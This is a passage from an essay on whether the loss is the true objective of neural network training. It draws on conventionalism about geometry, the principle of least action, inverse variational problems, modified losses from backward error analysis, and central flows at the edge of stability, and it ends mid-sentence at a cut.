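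Not every metric lets us describe the flow as steepest descent on a function. Suppose we multiply all squared Euclidean lengths by a positive factor c that varies from point to point. A candidate F then generates the original flow only if ∇F = c∇L. If c = φ′(L), then F = φ(L) works, because the change of metric cancels the change in speed caused by replacing L with φ(L). But if c = 1 + x² in the running example, the required gradient is (x + x³, 4y + 4x²y). Its cross-derivatives are 0 and 8xy, so no function has this gradient, and the original flow is not steepest descent under this metric.

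Conventionalists about spacetime face a similar obstacle. In *The Geometry of Conventionality*, Weatherall and Manchak (2013) ask whether an ordinary force field can compensate for a change of geometry. An ordinary force, in their sense, depends linearly on a body's velocity, as in electromagnetism. In Newtonian gravitation, such a field lets one choose among many standards of unaccelerated motion. In relativity, no such field can compensate for rescaling all distances and times by a factor that varies from place to place, because the required acceleration depends quadratically on velocity. A more exotic field could, but Weatherall and Manchak remark that one can be a conventionalist about anything if one is willing to postulate enough, such as an evil demon. They suggest comparing what each convention requires one to postulate.

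Dürr and Ben-Menahem defended conventionalism against this result in *Why Reichenbach wasn't entirely wrong, and Poincaré was almost right*. Mulder reports that they argue the proof relies on assumptions a conventionalist can reject, including assumptions about the form of the force and the type of geometry. Mulder concludes that the proof defeats Reichenbach's claim about arbitrary geometries if universal forces behave like ordinary ones, but leaves some alternatives open. View three doesn't need the claim about arbitrary geometries, because one workable alternative is enough to raise the question of which loss is the true one.

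### Does equivalence make the choice arbitrary?

The usual objection to conventionalism is that two descriptions can fit all the observations without being equally good. Roberts reviews several versions. The philosopher Michael Friedman appealed to parsimony, and Hilary Putnam argued that an unusual geometry would ruin other parts of physics. For example, under Hooke's law, a spring's force is proportional to how far it is stretched. With an unusual definition of distance, the force would depend on a complicated function of that distance, and Putnam thought this function would be what people ordinarily mean by length.

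Putnam's argument applies well to training. Replacing L with (x² + y²)/2 removes the coefficient 4 from the function, but the coefficient reappears in the metric, which has to change whenever someone edits the coefficient. The metric now contains the information that was in the loss, so the new description has not really eliminated L.

Conventionalists reply that calling a choice conventional does not make it arbitrary. DiSalle points out that Poincaré and Reichenbach allowed for rational choice among geometries. Poincaré thought Euclidean geometry would always be the most convenient, because it is the simplest and agrees well enough with the behavior of solid objects. *Reconsidering Conventionalism* holds that such advantages are practical and not evidence of truth. A defender of view three can therefore recommend L for nearly every purpose, including predicting the effects of edits, and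 still deny that L is the true objective.

This reply works for the choice between L with step size η and 2L with step size η/2, which no run of gradient descent can distinguish. It is less convincing for pairs of functions and metrics. *Reconsidering Conventionalism* requires the alternatives to be distinct theories, since rewriting one theory in different notation gives only a trivial convention. If the metric diag(1, 1/4) stays fixed, the description fails view two's test once someone edits the loss. If a general rule recalculates the metric from the gradient of L after each edit, the description gives correct predictions but looks like L in another notation.

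The consensus systems described earlier, in which connected nodes average their numbers, avoid this dilemma. Electrical energy and relative entropy each have a formula for computing the metric from the connection strengths. If someone strengthens a connection, both formulas predict the new flow correctly, and neither function was invented to imitate the other. This is a much better case for conventionalism than (x² + y²)/2, though it does not come from neural networks.

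Roberts doubts that nontrivial conventions survive as knowledge grows. He argues that geometry looks conventional only while its description is incomplete. His example is extra dimensions of space, where a new theory can connect the seemingly free choice to the rest of physics. A record of the parameters is incomplete in this sense, because it omits the program and therefore the function it differentiates. A defender of view three can reply that this function belongs to one way of computing the motion, and that the second program described under view two computes the same motion from a different function.

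## View four: a function that a process minimizes need not be its objective

On the first three views, the objective is among the functions that account for the parameters' motion. Defenders of view four deny that accounting for the motion, however well, is enough to make a function the objective. A soap film on a wire frame settles into a shape of least area, and a hanging chain settles where its potential energy is lowest. Physicists predict both shapes by solving a minimization problem, but nobody concludes that the film or the chain has an objective. By the same reasoning, minimizing a function does not give training an objective either. An objective requires something more, such as a purpose or a standard of success.

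The history of physics gives this view some support. Prominent eighteenth-century physicists believed that nature aimed to minimize a certain quantity, and later physicists dropped this belief but kept the mathematics.

### Action and the Euler-Lagrange equation

The quantity was the action, a number assigned to a whole path. In its modern form, the action is the integral over time of the Lagrangian, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. According to the principle of least action, a body that travels between two given points in a given time takes a path on which the action is stationary, so small changes to the path leave the action the same to first order.

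Glick's *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics* illustrates the principle with a body moving up and down under gravity. Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it two seconds later. If gravity accelerates it at 10 meters per second squared, the ball rises 5 meters, and its action is about −33 joule-seconds. On a path of the same shape that rises 10 meters, the action would be zero, as it would be if the ball stayed in the thrower's hand. Going higher increases the potential energy, which lowers the action, but it also requires more speed, which raises the action. The real path balances these effects so that the action is as low as possible.

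The general condition for a stationary action takes a few lines to derive. Let Λ(θ, v, t) be any Lagrangian, where v is the velocity dθ/dt. (Physicists write L for the Lagrangian, but here L is the loss.) Change the path by a small amount h(t) that is zero at both ends. To first order, the action changes by

∫ (∂Λ/∂θ · h + ∂Λ/∂v · dh/dt) dt = ∫ (∂Λ/∂θ − d/dt ∂Λ/∂v) · h dt,

where the second form follows from integration by parts. This is zero for every h only if

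d/dt (∂Λ/∂v) = ∂Λ/∂θ,

which is the Euler-Lagrange equation. For a body of mass m with potential energy V, it becomes m d²θ/dt² = −∇V, Newton's second law. The principle and Newton's law therefore agree about the motion. They differ in form, because Newton's law gives the acceleration from the present state, whereas the principle compares whole paths whose end point is already given.

### Does nature economize?

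Because the principle refers to an end point, it looked like evidence for final causes, which explain an event by the purpose it serves. Pierre Maupertuis drew this conclusion in the 1740s. He defined the action as mass times speed times distance, added up along the path, and called it a fund that nature saves. Leonhard Euler had found an equivalent principle independently and defended Maupertuis's interpretation for about a decade.

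Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that mathematics defeated this interpretation, and that experiments and general objections to final causes contributed little. If action is something that nature spends, then spending it should differ from receiving it, and zero action should mean that nature spends none. But Euler himself observed in 1753 that the sign of the action does not matter and that the action contains an arbitrary constant. Maupertuis also had to restate the principle for collisions and again for bodies at rest. Each version minimized a different quantity, which undermined the claim that nature economizes on a single one.

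The action is also not always a minimum. Suppose a lamp and an eye lie on opposite sides of the center of a circular mirror of radius 1, each half a unit from the center. Light from the lamp can reach the eye by reflecting at a point on the mirror equidistant from both, a path 2.236 units long. A path that touches the mirror 30 degrees farther around would be only 2.189 units long. The light's path is longer than paths that touch the mirror at nearby points on either side, and since the light's speed is constant, its action is greater too.

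Veldman doubts that this example was decisive by itself, because a defender could have said that nature minimizes the action wherever the geometry allows. Euler's own attempt to defend the principle weakened it more. He tried to prove that the principles for rest and for motion were equivalent, from the premise that nature intends to be sparing. He obtained a constant minus the action, so the quantity that nature was supposed to save had the wrong sign. He replied that the difference between a maximum and a minimum was "of no consequence in Nature itself", which contradicted his premise. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who gave the principle a general form, regarded it as a simple result of the laws of mechanics.

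The principle later regained its standing without the economics. Stöltzner (2002), in *The Principle of Least Action as the Logical Empiricist's Shibboleth*, describes how physicists around 1900 used it to unify mechanics, electrodynamics, thermodynamics and relativity. Max Planck gave it the highest position among physical laws, because Einstein's relativity had overturned so many other principles and left this one intact. Such respect did not bring back final causes. There is now fairly general agreement within physics that teleological notions are fruitless or worse, according to Stöltzner, in *To what extent does formal teleology still make sense?*

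Philosophers still disagree about whether the principle explains anything. *Between Laws and Models* uses the mathematics above to argue against final causes. The Euler-Lagrange equations are equivalent to the principle in the cases considered, and they suggest ordinary causes that act from moment to moment, so an interpretation by ordinary causes is at least as good as one by final causes.

Katzav (2004), in *Dispositions and the Principle of Least Action*, argues that the principle explains why a system has its equations of motion, by comparing the actions it could have had. He thinks this conflicts with the theory that events are ultimately explained by the dispositions of objects, such as salt's tendency to dissolve. Ellis (2005) replies in *Katzav on the limitations of dispositionalism* that being Lagrangian is itself an essential property of every physical system. Smart and Thébault,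 in *Dispositions and the Principle of Least Action Revisited*, object to one of Katzav's reasons, that physicists usually derive the equations from the principle rather than the reverse. They think this shows only what physicists find convenient. For example, David Hilbert largely used an action to reach the field equations of general relativity, but Einstein reached them by another route.

Quantum theory offers an explanation of how a body could find the right path without trying the others. In Richard Feynman's formulation, every possible path contributes to the outcome, with a phase proportional to its action. The contributions cancel where the action varies quickly from path to path and reinforce one another where it is stationary. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem holds that this completely defeats the teleological interpretation. Terekhovich (2015) instead treats the possible paths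 as part of reality, and interprets the action as a measure of each possible history's degree of "essence", which is highest only in the actual history.

Glick finds Ben-Menahem's argument inconclusive, because the meaning of the sum over paths is unclear and because a principle can reveal something real even if it follows from a deeper theory. But he doubts that the principle is teleological in any familiar sense. The end point of the path is given as part of the problem, and nothing makes it a good place to reach. He prefers to treat the principle as a constraint on the whole motion, like the conservation of energy.

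Katzav and Glick both accept the principle of least action as an explanation without treating low action as a goal, and Katzav explicitly sets final causes aside. Someone can therefore accept that a function explains how parameters move in training and still deny that the function is the objective.

### Many Lagrangians for the same motion

A second reason not to treat the action as a goal is that the same motion has many actions. The simplest way to get another is to add the total time derivative of some function G(θ, t) to the Lagrangian. This changes the action by G at the end minus G at the start, which is the same for every path between those two points, so the stationary paths stay the same.

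Other changes are less trivial. Consider a free particle, on which no force acts, moving along a line. If the Lagrangian is any function f(v) of the velocity alone, the Euler-Lagrange equation is

f″(v) dv/dt = 0.

If the second derivative f″ is never zero, the velocity must be constant, so v², eᵛ and −v² all give the correct motion. Suppose the particle covers one unit of distance in one unit of time. At constant speed, the integral of v² is 1. If it instead spends half the time at speed 0.5 and half at speed 1.5, the integral is 1.25. The real motion minimizes the integral of v² and therefore maximizes the integral of −v², and there is no reason in the motion itself to prefer one description over the other.

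The general question is whether the solutions of given equations for the accelerations are exactly those of some set of Euler-Lagrange equations. *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2014) credits the question to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887, and *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints* (2026) traces its modern form to Jesse Douglas in 1941. *The inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2020) explains that the problem amounts to finding a multiplier, an invertible matrix that turns the given equations into Euler-Lagrange form. For the free particle, the multiplier is the number f″(v). A multiplier must satisfy the Helmholtz conditions, and each invertible matrix that does yields at least one Lagrangian.

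A system with one coordinate always has a Lagrangian. Douglas settled the case of two coordinates, but for more than two there is no complete classification, according to *Isotropic submanifolds and the inverse problem for mechanical constrained systems* (2014). Some systems, such as the pair d²x/dt² = x² + y², d²y/dt² = x, have no Lagrangian with an invertible multiplier, as one can check from the Helmholtz conditions.

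The running example shows how wide the choice can be when a Lagrangian does exist. Let a particle slide without friction in the bowl L = (x² + 4y²)/2, so that d²x/dt² = −x and d²y/dt² = −4y. For any nonzero numbers a and b, the Lagrangian

a(v_x² − x²)/2 + b(v_y² − 4y²)/2

gives these two equations. With a = b = 1, the potential energy is L. With a = 1 and b = 1/4, it is (x² + y²)/2, and the kinetic energy measures velocity with the metric diag(1, 1/4), the same one that made gradient flow into steepest descent on (x² + y²)/2. With a = 1 and b = −1, the potential energy becomes (x² − 4y²)/2, which has a saddle at the origin instead of a minimum.

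Smart and Thébault write that one can "uniquely specify" the Lagrangian of each physical system. This is true only once physicists adopt a rule for choosing it, such as kinetic minus potential energy with agreed definitions of both. There is also more freedom in choosing a Lagrangian than in choosing a descent function. Functions that generate the same gradient flow generally share their minima, whereas the potential energy in a Lagrangian need not have a minimum at those points.

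### An action for every flow

Gradient flow involves velocities but no accelerations, so it does not immediately fit this scheme. There is nevertheless an easy way to give it an action, and the same method works for any flow, whether or not it goes downhill. Suppose that the parameters obey dθ/dt = g(θ), and consider the integral

∫ |dθ/dt − g(θ)|² dt.

The action is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the path follows the flow. Every flow therefore minimizes an action, even one that circles the origin forever and has no descent function.

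For gradient flow, g = −∇L, and expanding the square gives

|dθ/dt + ∇L|² = |dθ/dt|² + |∇L|² + 2 dL/dt.

By the chain rule, the cross term is twice the time derivative of the loss. Its integral depends only on the two end points, so it drops out of the Euler-Lagrange equation, which is

d²θ/dt² = H∇L,

where H is the Hessian of L. The loss now appears only through the squared length of its gradient, which is the same for L and −L. Gradient descent and gradient ascent on L both satisfy this equation.

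In the running example, the Euler-Lagrange equations are d²x/dt² = x and d²y/dt² = 16y. Descent is one solution, and ascent, in which x and y grow as fast as they shrink in descent, is another. In a third, x shrinks while y grows, which is gradient flow on the saddle (x² − 4y²)/2. The loss, its negative and the saddle all have the same squared gradient, x² + 16y². Someone who knew only the Euler-Lagrange equations could not tell whether the run was minimizing the loss, maximizing it, or minimizing it in one direction and maximizing it in the other.

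The discarded cross term matters if the end point is free. Suppose the loss is x²/2, with a single parameter that starts at x = 1 and moves for one unit of time. Minimizing the full integral gives gradient flow, which ends at x = 0.368. Without the cross term, the minimizing path ends at x = 0.648. The full integral distinguishes descent from ascent only because its formula already contains the direction of the flow.

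The ambiguity arises because the flow is a gradient flow. Reversing a gradient flow always gives another solution of the Euler-Lagrange equation, but this need not hold for other flows. In the circling flow dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x, for example, the cross term is not the time derivative of any function, so it stays in the equation, and circling in the opposite direction is not a solution.

This construction is the clearest argument for view four. If minimizing some integral were enough to have an objective, every flow would have one, even a flow that goes around in circles.

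### The Bregman Lagrangian

A defender of actions might answer that this one is contrived, since it only measures the failure to follow a flow that one already knows. Training with momentum has a more natural action. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov introduced a form of momentum that lowers a convex loss faster than gradient descent can guarantee. After k steps, the excess loss is at most proportional to 1/k² instead of 1/k. As the step size shrinks, the method approaches the motion

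d²θ/dt² + (3/t) dθ/dt + ∇L = 0,

which describes a particle rolling on the loss with friction that fades over time. This is the Euler-Lagrange equation of t³(|v|²/2 − L), which is kinetic minus potential energy with a weight that grows with time.

Wibisono, Wilson and Jordan (2016), in *A Variational Perspective on Accelerated Methods in Optimization*, place this example in a large family, the Bregman Lagrangians:

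Λ = e^(α+γ) [D(θ + e^(−α)v, θ) − e^β L(θ)].

Here α, β and γ are functions of time that weight the terms. D is a Bregman divergence, a generalized squared distance built from a convex function h. D(p, q) is the height of h at p above the tangent to h at q, and it equals half the squared Euclidean distance if h is |θ|²/2. Wibisono and colleagues prove that if L is convex, dγ/dt = e^α, and dβ/dt ≤ e^α, then the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−β).

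The family is closed under time dilation: following one member's curve at a different speed gives the solution for another member. If τ(t) is the new clock, β(t) and γ(t) become β(τ(t)) and γ(τ(t)), and α(t) becomes α(τ(t)) + log(dτ/dt). For instance, the version that lowers the excess loss at the rate 1/t⁴ follows the same curve as Nesterov's 1/t² version, with t² as its clock. As with monotone transformations of the loss under view three, the path does not determine the clock. But a program can't gain unlimited speed this way. Wibisono and colleagues found that the most obvious way of turning the equations into steps is unstable, even for a quadratic loss in two dimensions.

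Gradient flow is a limiting case of Lagrangian motion. The Lagrangian e^(t/m)(m|v|²/2 − L) describes a particle of mass m with friction, whose motion obeys m d²θ/dt² + dθ/dt = −∇L. As m goes to zero, this equation becomes gradient flow. *On Accelerated Methods in Optimization* (2015) likewise interprets a family of rescaled gradient flows as the "massless limit" of Lagrangian motion.

*Rethinking the Variational Interpretation of Nesterov's Accelerated Method* (Zhang, Orvieto and Daneshmand, 2021) shows that Nesterov's method often does not minimize the Bregman action. On a quadratic loss with sharpness S, the path minimizes the action only over short intervals. Over any interval longer than √(40/S), it is a saddle point, so some small changes to the path raise the action and others lower it. In the running example, S is 4 and the limit is about 3.2 units of time. With constant friction,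 the path minimizes the action over every interval if the friction coefficient is at least 2√S, but that much friction removes both the oscillations and the acceleration.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a different Lagrangian might have better properties. Adding a time derivative to the Lagrangian cannot turn the saddle into a minimum, because it changes the action of every path between the same end points equally. Other Lagrangians with an invertible multiplier cannot do so either if they depend only on position, velocity and time. A path stops being a minimum once neighboring solutions from the same starting point meet it again, and the equation of motion alone determines when that happens. The path does minimize the integral of the squared length of the left side of Nesterov's equation, but this is the all-purpose construction again.

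Wibisono and colleagues also prove convergence without using the action. They use a separate descent function, which adds the weighted excess loss to a Bregman divergence from the minimum. *Unifying Variational View of Accelerated Primal-Dual Methods* (2026) extends the recipe beyond minimization to constrained problems, in which one group of variables descends a function while another group ascends it. It does this by reversing the sign of the potential term for the second group.

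### Is the loss like an action?

An obvious objection to comparing the loss with an action is that the program uses the loss directly, computing the gradient of L at the current parameters to take the next step. No part of the program evaluates an action, which would require the rest of the run. Feynman asked how light could find the quickest path, and whether it smells the nearby paths to compare them, but training raises no such question. The modified loss is more like an action in that the program never computes it.

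This objection shows that L has a causal role that the action lacks, and the effects of editing L (see view two) confirm this. But a causal role may not be enough to make L an objective. Potential energy is a closer physical counterpart of the loss than action is, because its gradient gives the force at each point. Yet a hanging chain, which settles where its potential energy is lowest, has no goal. One could reply that the program computes with the loss, while the chain does not compute its potential energy.

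The computation does not determine the objective either. Suppose a physicist wants to simulate a bead moving through thick syrup, where the bead's velocity is proportional to the force on it. If the potential energy is L, Euler's method with step size η gives the gradient descent program. The simulation and the training run therefore compute the same gradients, produce the same parameters and change in the same way when someone edits L. If the bead comes to rest in a local minimum far above the lowest point, the physicist's simulation has succeeded, because a real bead would stop there too, but an engineer who wanted a low loss would call the same run a failure.

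The two runs differ only in the standard by which people judge them. This supports view four's central claim, at least if "objective" means purpose. It also makes the view hard to apply, because the difference would not appear in the parameters or the code.

View four is most useful against the careless inference that any function training implicitly minimizes is also a goal of the trained network. The same caution applies to L, so the view gives no reason to prefer the nominal loss to its rivals. It also doesn't conflict with the other views about how the parameters move. A defender of view two can agree that training has no purpose of its own and still ask which function generates the motion.

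Advocates of L can argue that it is the objective because engineers chose it, since lowering it tends to produce useful models, whereas no one chose the action of a thrown ball. But engineers' purposes often diverge from L. Many engineers stop a run when the error on examples held back from training begins to rise, even though L is still falling. If their purpose determines the objective, then the objective is a useful model, and L is a means to it.

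## Does better prediction single out one function?

Under view one, the objective is the function whose gradient flow stays closest to the path the parameters take. The main candidate so far has been L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², which adds one step-size correction to the nominal loss L. If this function is a better candidate than L because it predicts the path better, a function with two corrections should be better still, and adding more might eventually lead to a single best function. Backward error analysis does supply more corrections, but from the second onward they are generally not the gradient of any function.

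### The second correction

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, carry the derivation one order further and obtain the flow

dθ/dt = −∇L − (η/2)H∇L − η²(⅓H²∇L + (1/12)∇³L[∇L, ∇L]).

Here H is the Hessian and ∇³L is the array of third derivatives, which gives a vector when the gradient fills two of its three slots. The error after one step is now of order η⁴ instead of η³. In the running example, where the third derivatives are zero, the new flow multiplies y by 0.606 in a step of size 0.1, compared with 0.619 for the flow with one correction and 0.600 for gradient descent.

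The first correction was the gradient of a function. To test whether the second is too, we can compare it with the gradient of ∇L·H∇L, which is 2H²∇L + ∇³L[∇L, ∇L]. The correction contains the same two terms, but the coefficient of the first is four times that of the second, rather than twice. Subtracting one-twelfth of the gradient from the correction leaves (1/6)H²∇L, so the correction is a gradient only if H²∇L is also a gradient.

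Let K be the rate at which H changes as the parameters move along ∇L. The cross-derivatives of H²∇L agree only where HK = KH, which roughly means that the directions of greatest and least curvature do not turn along the gradient. These directions never turn on a quadratic, where K is zero, but they do in Barrett and Dherin's two-parameter model. With u = v = 1, the model's loss is (1 − ab)²/2. At a = 2, b = 1, the two cross-derivatives of the correction are 66 and 71, so no function has this correction as its gradient.

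Any fixed flow that matches gradient descent to this order from every starting point must contain exactly this term. Most losses therefore have no second-order modified loss, at least if distance is Euclidean.

The difficulty comes from requiring a flow, as Cattaneo and Shigida's work on momentum shows. When they describe momentum as plain gradient steps, the second correction contains the same two terms in a ratio of two to one, which makes it a gradient. Converting those steps into a flow changes the ratio, so the correction is generally no longer a gradient. When the momentum coefficient is zero, the flow has the four-to-one ratio found above.

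Giving up Euclidean distance also removes the difficulty. Since ∇³L[∇L, ∇L] equals K∇L, the flow with both corrections is

dθ/dt = −G∇L, where G = I + (η/2)H + η²(⅓H² + (1/12)K).

Every matrix in G is symmetric, and G is positive definite if the step size is small. The terms without K sum to a matrix whose eigenvalues are all at least 13/16, whatever the curvature, so G can fail to be positive definite only if the third derivatives are large. The flow is therefore steepest descent on L under the metric G⁻¹. Unlike many of the metrics above, G⁻¹ stays continuous at a minimum, and it distorts distance only mildly. At a = 2, b = 1 with step size 0.1, its condition number is about 1.5.

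In the running example, both descriptions can match every step of the run exactly. At step size 0.1, a flow does this if x shrinks at the rate −ln(0.9)/0.1 = 1.054 and y at the rate −ln(0.6)/0.1 = 5.108. This flow is steepest descent on (1.054x² + 5.108y²)/2 under Euclidean distance. It is also steepest descent on L under the metric diag(0.949, 0.783), because 1/0.949 = 1.054 and 4/0.783 = 5.108.

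Perfect prediction therefore does not distinguish a modified function with ordinary distance from the nominal loss L with modified distance. View one selects the modified function by holding distance fixed, but for most losses no such function exists beyond the first correction. If its defenders let distance vary, a function exists again at second order, but that function can be L.

### A series with no limit

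Rosca and colleagues point out that the full series of corrections usually diverges and is only asymptotic, so the corrections usually don't add up to a definite flow, let alone one that descends a function. With a fixed number of terms, an asymptotic series becomes accurate as η goes to zero, but for a fixed η, adding more terms eventually makes it less accurate.

The series 1 − η + 2η² − 6η³ + 24η⁴ − …, whose coefficients are factorials, shows the pattern. It approximates the integral of e^(−t)/(1 + ηt) over all positive t. At η = 0.1 its terms shrink to about 0.0004 near the tenth and then grow, and the term in η²⁵ is larger than 1. The best approach, called optimal truncation, is to stop adding terms near the smallest one. Here that leaves an error of about 0.0002, and no other stopping point does much better. At η = 0.05 the smallest term is only about 0.00000002.

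Numerical analysts have proved similar bounds for backward error analysis. If the loss is analytic, stopping at the best term leaves an error per step that shrinks exponentially as the step size falls. The best flow is still slightly ambiguous, because the best term depends on the step size and stopping one term earlier or later does about as well. With small steps, this ambiguity is far too small to matter, so it is a weak objection to view one.

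With larger steps the trouble is more serious. In a direction where a quadratic loss has curvature λ, the series for the rate of shrinking is

λ(1 + ηλ/2 + (ηλ)²/3 + …),

which adds up to −ln(1 − ηλ)/η if ηλ is between 0 and 1, and diverges if ηλ is 1 or more. The table shows the factor by which the parameter changes in one step of size 0.1, for curvatures of 4 and 15.

| Terms kept | Curvature 4 | Curvature 15 |
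|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.670 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.619 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.606 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.602 | 0.007 |
| Gradient descent | 0.600 | −0.500 |

At curvature 15, gradient descent jumps over the minimum at every step, which no flow can do (see view two). Each added term only brings the parameter closer to zero.

The training run itself works as it should. The parameter goes from 1 to −0.5 and then to 0.25, and each step cuts the loss, 7.5θ², to a quarter of its previous value. The nominal loss is a valid descent function here, as is θ⁴, although no gradient flow on any function, under any metric, follows the parameter's path.

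Rosca and colleagues get past this obstacle with complex numbers. They keep the terms of the series that contain only the gradient and the Hessian, and replace their sum with the logarithm it equals when it converges. The result is the principal flow:

dθ/dt = Σᵢ [ln(1 − ηλᵢ)/(ηλᵢ)] (∇L·uᵢ)uᵢ,

where λᵢ and uᵢ are the curvatures and their directions. On quadratics it is exact at every step size. When ηλ = 1.5 the logarithm is ln(0.5) + iπ, so the parameter makes a half-turn through the complex plane during each step. It starts at 1, passes through about 0.71i halfway, and arrives at −0.5.

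The principal flow also moves the parameters away from a minimum with curvature above 2/η, as gradient descent does. On a quadratic, every truncated series wrongly predicts convergence to such a minimum. In a small network trained on random data, the principal flow followed gradient descent more closely than the other flows over a few steps. When the curvature was above 2/η, its error built up over longer stretches. Rosca and colleagues think this is probably because the flow's parameters become complex-valued, while those of gradient descent stay real.

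The principal flow predicts better, but it doesn't give view one an objective. Even where the flow is real, it is not always the gradient flow of a real function. Where curvature is below 1/η, all its coefficients are real and negative, so it is again steepest descent on L under a changed metric.

### At the edge of stability

Neural network training commonly reaches the regime where these methods fail. The sharpness tends to rise, for reasons that remain unexplained, until it reaches 2/η, and then it hovers there. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) tested the first-order modified loss on both sides of this threshold. They trained a small convolutional network, using the full training set at every step, and compared its parameters with those of several flows started from the same point.

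While training was stable, the flow of L stayed close to gradient descent, and the modified flow stayed visibly closer. At the edge of stability, both flows drifted far from the actual parameters. Most of the total discrepancy between gradient descent and gradient flow arose there, and the correction did not usefully reduce it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may matter more with momentum.

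A loss with three parameters shows why the correction fails:

L = ½sy² − 0.03s + 0.04z.

The loss has a valley with its floor at y = 0, and the curvature across the valley is s. Raising s lowers the loss, so the valley narrows as training proceeds. (The loss has no minimum, but that does not matter here.) With step size 0.1, the edge of stability is at s = 20.

On the valley floor, every correction is zero because the gradient has no y component and every nonzero higher derivative is taken twice with respect to y. Under the corrected flow, s therefore rises past 20 at the constant rate 0.03, however many terms are included. Gradient descent does the same if it starts exactly on the floor. But if it starts slightly to one side, y changes sign at every step, and its magnitude grows once s is above 20. The derivative of L with respect to s is y²/2 − 0.03, so the oscillation pushes s back down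 once y² exceeds 0.06. For s to hover near 20, the average of y² must be 0.06.

Cohen and colleagues turn this mechanism into a general method by following the average of the oscillating parameters, θ̄. Suppose the parameters are at θ̄ + xu, where u is the direction of greatest curvature and x changes sign at each step. Expanding the gradient around θ̄ gives

∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where S is the sharpness. Over several steps the middle term averages to zero, but the last does not, because x² is never negative. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged parameters follow

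dθ̄/dt = −(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

To find σ², Cohen and colleagues use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. By the chain rule it changes at the rate −∇S·∇L − ½σ²‖∇S‖². Setting this to zero gives

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖².

In the valley, the averaged gradient is (−0.03, 0, 0.04) and ∇S is (1, 0, 0), with components in the order s, y, z. The formula gives σ² = 0.06, as before. Then s stays at 20 while z falls at a rate of 0.04.

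The resulting equation is the central flow for one oscillating direction. If the sharpness is below 2/η, or the gradient flow of L is reducing it, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as that gradient flow. A more general version handles several oscillating directions. In one run with step size 0.01, the sharpness of a vision transformer reached the threshold of 2/η = 200 around step 2,900, and a second curvature reached it around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the parameters throughout, while gradient flow moved steadily away. The central flow also did well in similar tests on several other architectures, including sequence models.

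### Penalty or constraint

By view one's own standard, the central flow is much the better predictor at the edge of stability. But it is not obvious which function it descends. The formula above looks like gradient descent on L plus a penalty on sharpness. Substituting the value of σ² gives an equivalent formula:

dθ̄/dt = −(I − ∇S∇Sᵀ/‖∇S‖²)∇L.

The matrix in brackets removes only the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. The averaged parameters can then be described as descending the nominal loss under the constraint that S not exceed 2/η. In the valley, the penalty cancels the pull of −0.03 on s, and the constraint prevents s from rising, so under either description only z changes.

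Cohen and colleagues use the second form to prove that L never rises along the central flow. L falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the projected gradient, which is 0.0016 in the valley, compared with 0.0025 for gradient flow. This result applies to the loss at the averaged parameters. The loss at the actual parameters rises and falls as they oscillate, and is higher by about σ²/η on average, or 0.6 in the valley.

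If view one requires one fixed function, the penalty reading has a weakness, because the strength σ² changes during training and L + ½σ²S is therefore a different function at each moment. Treating σ² as a function of the parameters and differentiating it too would add another term, so the gradient would no longer match the flow. Under the constraint reading, both the function and the permitted region stay fixed.

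A third reading also uses a fixed function:

L + c × max(0, S − 2/η).

In the valley, any constant c above 0.03 works. Below s = 20 the added term has no effect, and just above 20 it pushes s down faster than L pushes it up. Gradient flow on this function therefore slides along the boundary exactly as the central flow does. The added term is arbitrary, because every sufficiently large c gives the same motion from any start in the stable region. The central flow never crosses the boundary, so the function equals L at every point the flow visits.

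We can even drop both the penalty and the constraint. L decreases along the central flow wherever the flow is moving, so by the earlier theorem the flow is steepest descent on L under some metric. In the valley, the flow's direction is about 37 degrees from −∇L, and the least distorted such metric has condition number 4.

These descriptions give the same averaged path, so measuring that path more accurately cannot show which one is better. The oscillations give the penalty reading some independent support. Cohen and colleagues compute σ² from the gradients of L and S without fitting it to the oscillations, yet it closely matched the variance they measured in the vision transformer. The penalty therefore describes how the process keeps sharpness down, which the constraint does not.

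The two readings can also differ when the approximation behind them fails. In one network trained with logistic loss, the sharpness midway between steps settled noticeably below 2/η, and the central flow, whose expansion ignores derivatives of the loss beyond the third, predicted the wrong σ². A constraint that holds sharpness at 2/η does not fit this result. Damian and others' earlier correction for a single oscillating direction keeps the penalty form σ²∇S but needs the exact shape of the loss along that direction to calculate σ². The central flow also becomes less accurate with larger step sizes, sudden spikes in the loss and less smooth networks. Its derivation is heuristic, and nobody has yet proved when it holds.

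### Tracking the oscillation itself

View one might also be expected to explain the back-and-forth motion that averaging removes. But when that motion is a cycle, no function of the parameters can fall at every step, and better approximation cannot change this. Consider the one-parameter loss 21w²/2 − w⁴/4 with step size 0.1. At w = 1 the slope is 20, so gradient descent moves to −1, where the slope is −20, and then back to 1. Nearby starts settle into the same cycle. A function that fell at every step would have to be lower at −1 than at 1 and also lower at 1 than at −1, which is impossible. The nominal loss equals 10.25 at both points, and any other function of w that never rises along the cycle must also have equal values at both.

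Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, deal with such cases by following two consecutive points instead of one. They track the midpoint, θ̄, and half the difference between the points, δ, as if the parameters were the two ends of a rod. Since δ may change sign at each step, they record the matrix Σ = δδᵀ, which does not. Gradient descent then obeys two exact equations:

θ̄ₖ₊₁ − θ̄ₖ = −(η/2)(∇L₊ + ∇L₋),

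Σₖ₊₁ − Σₖ = (η²/4)(∇L₊∇L₊ᵀ + ∇L₋∇L₋ᵀ) − 2Σₖ,

where ∇L₊ and ∇L₋ are the gradients at θ̄ + δ and θ̄ − δ. Rod Flow replaces these changes with continuous ones and adds a small correction to the first equation. In the example, the midpoint rests at w = 0 and Rod Flow correctly predicts a half-length of 1. The central flow cannot describe this state, because the sharpness at the midpoint is 21, above the limit of 20.

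Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, separates the oscillation into a direction u and a magnitude x:

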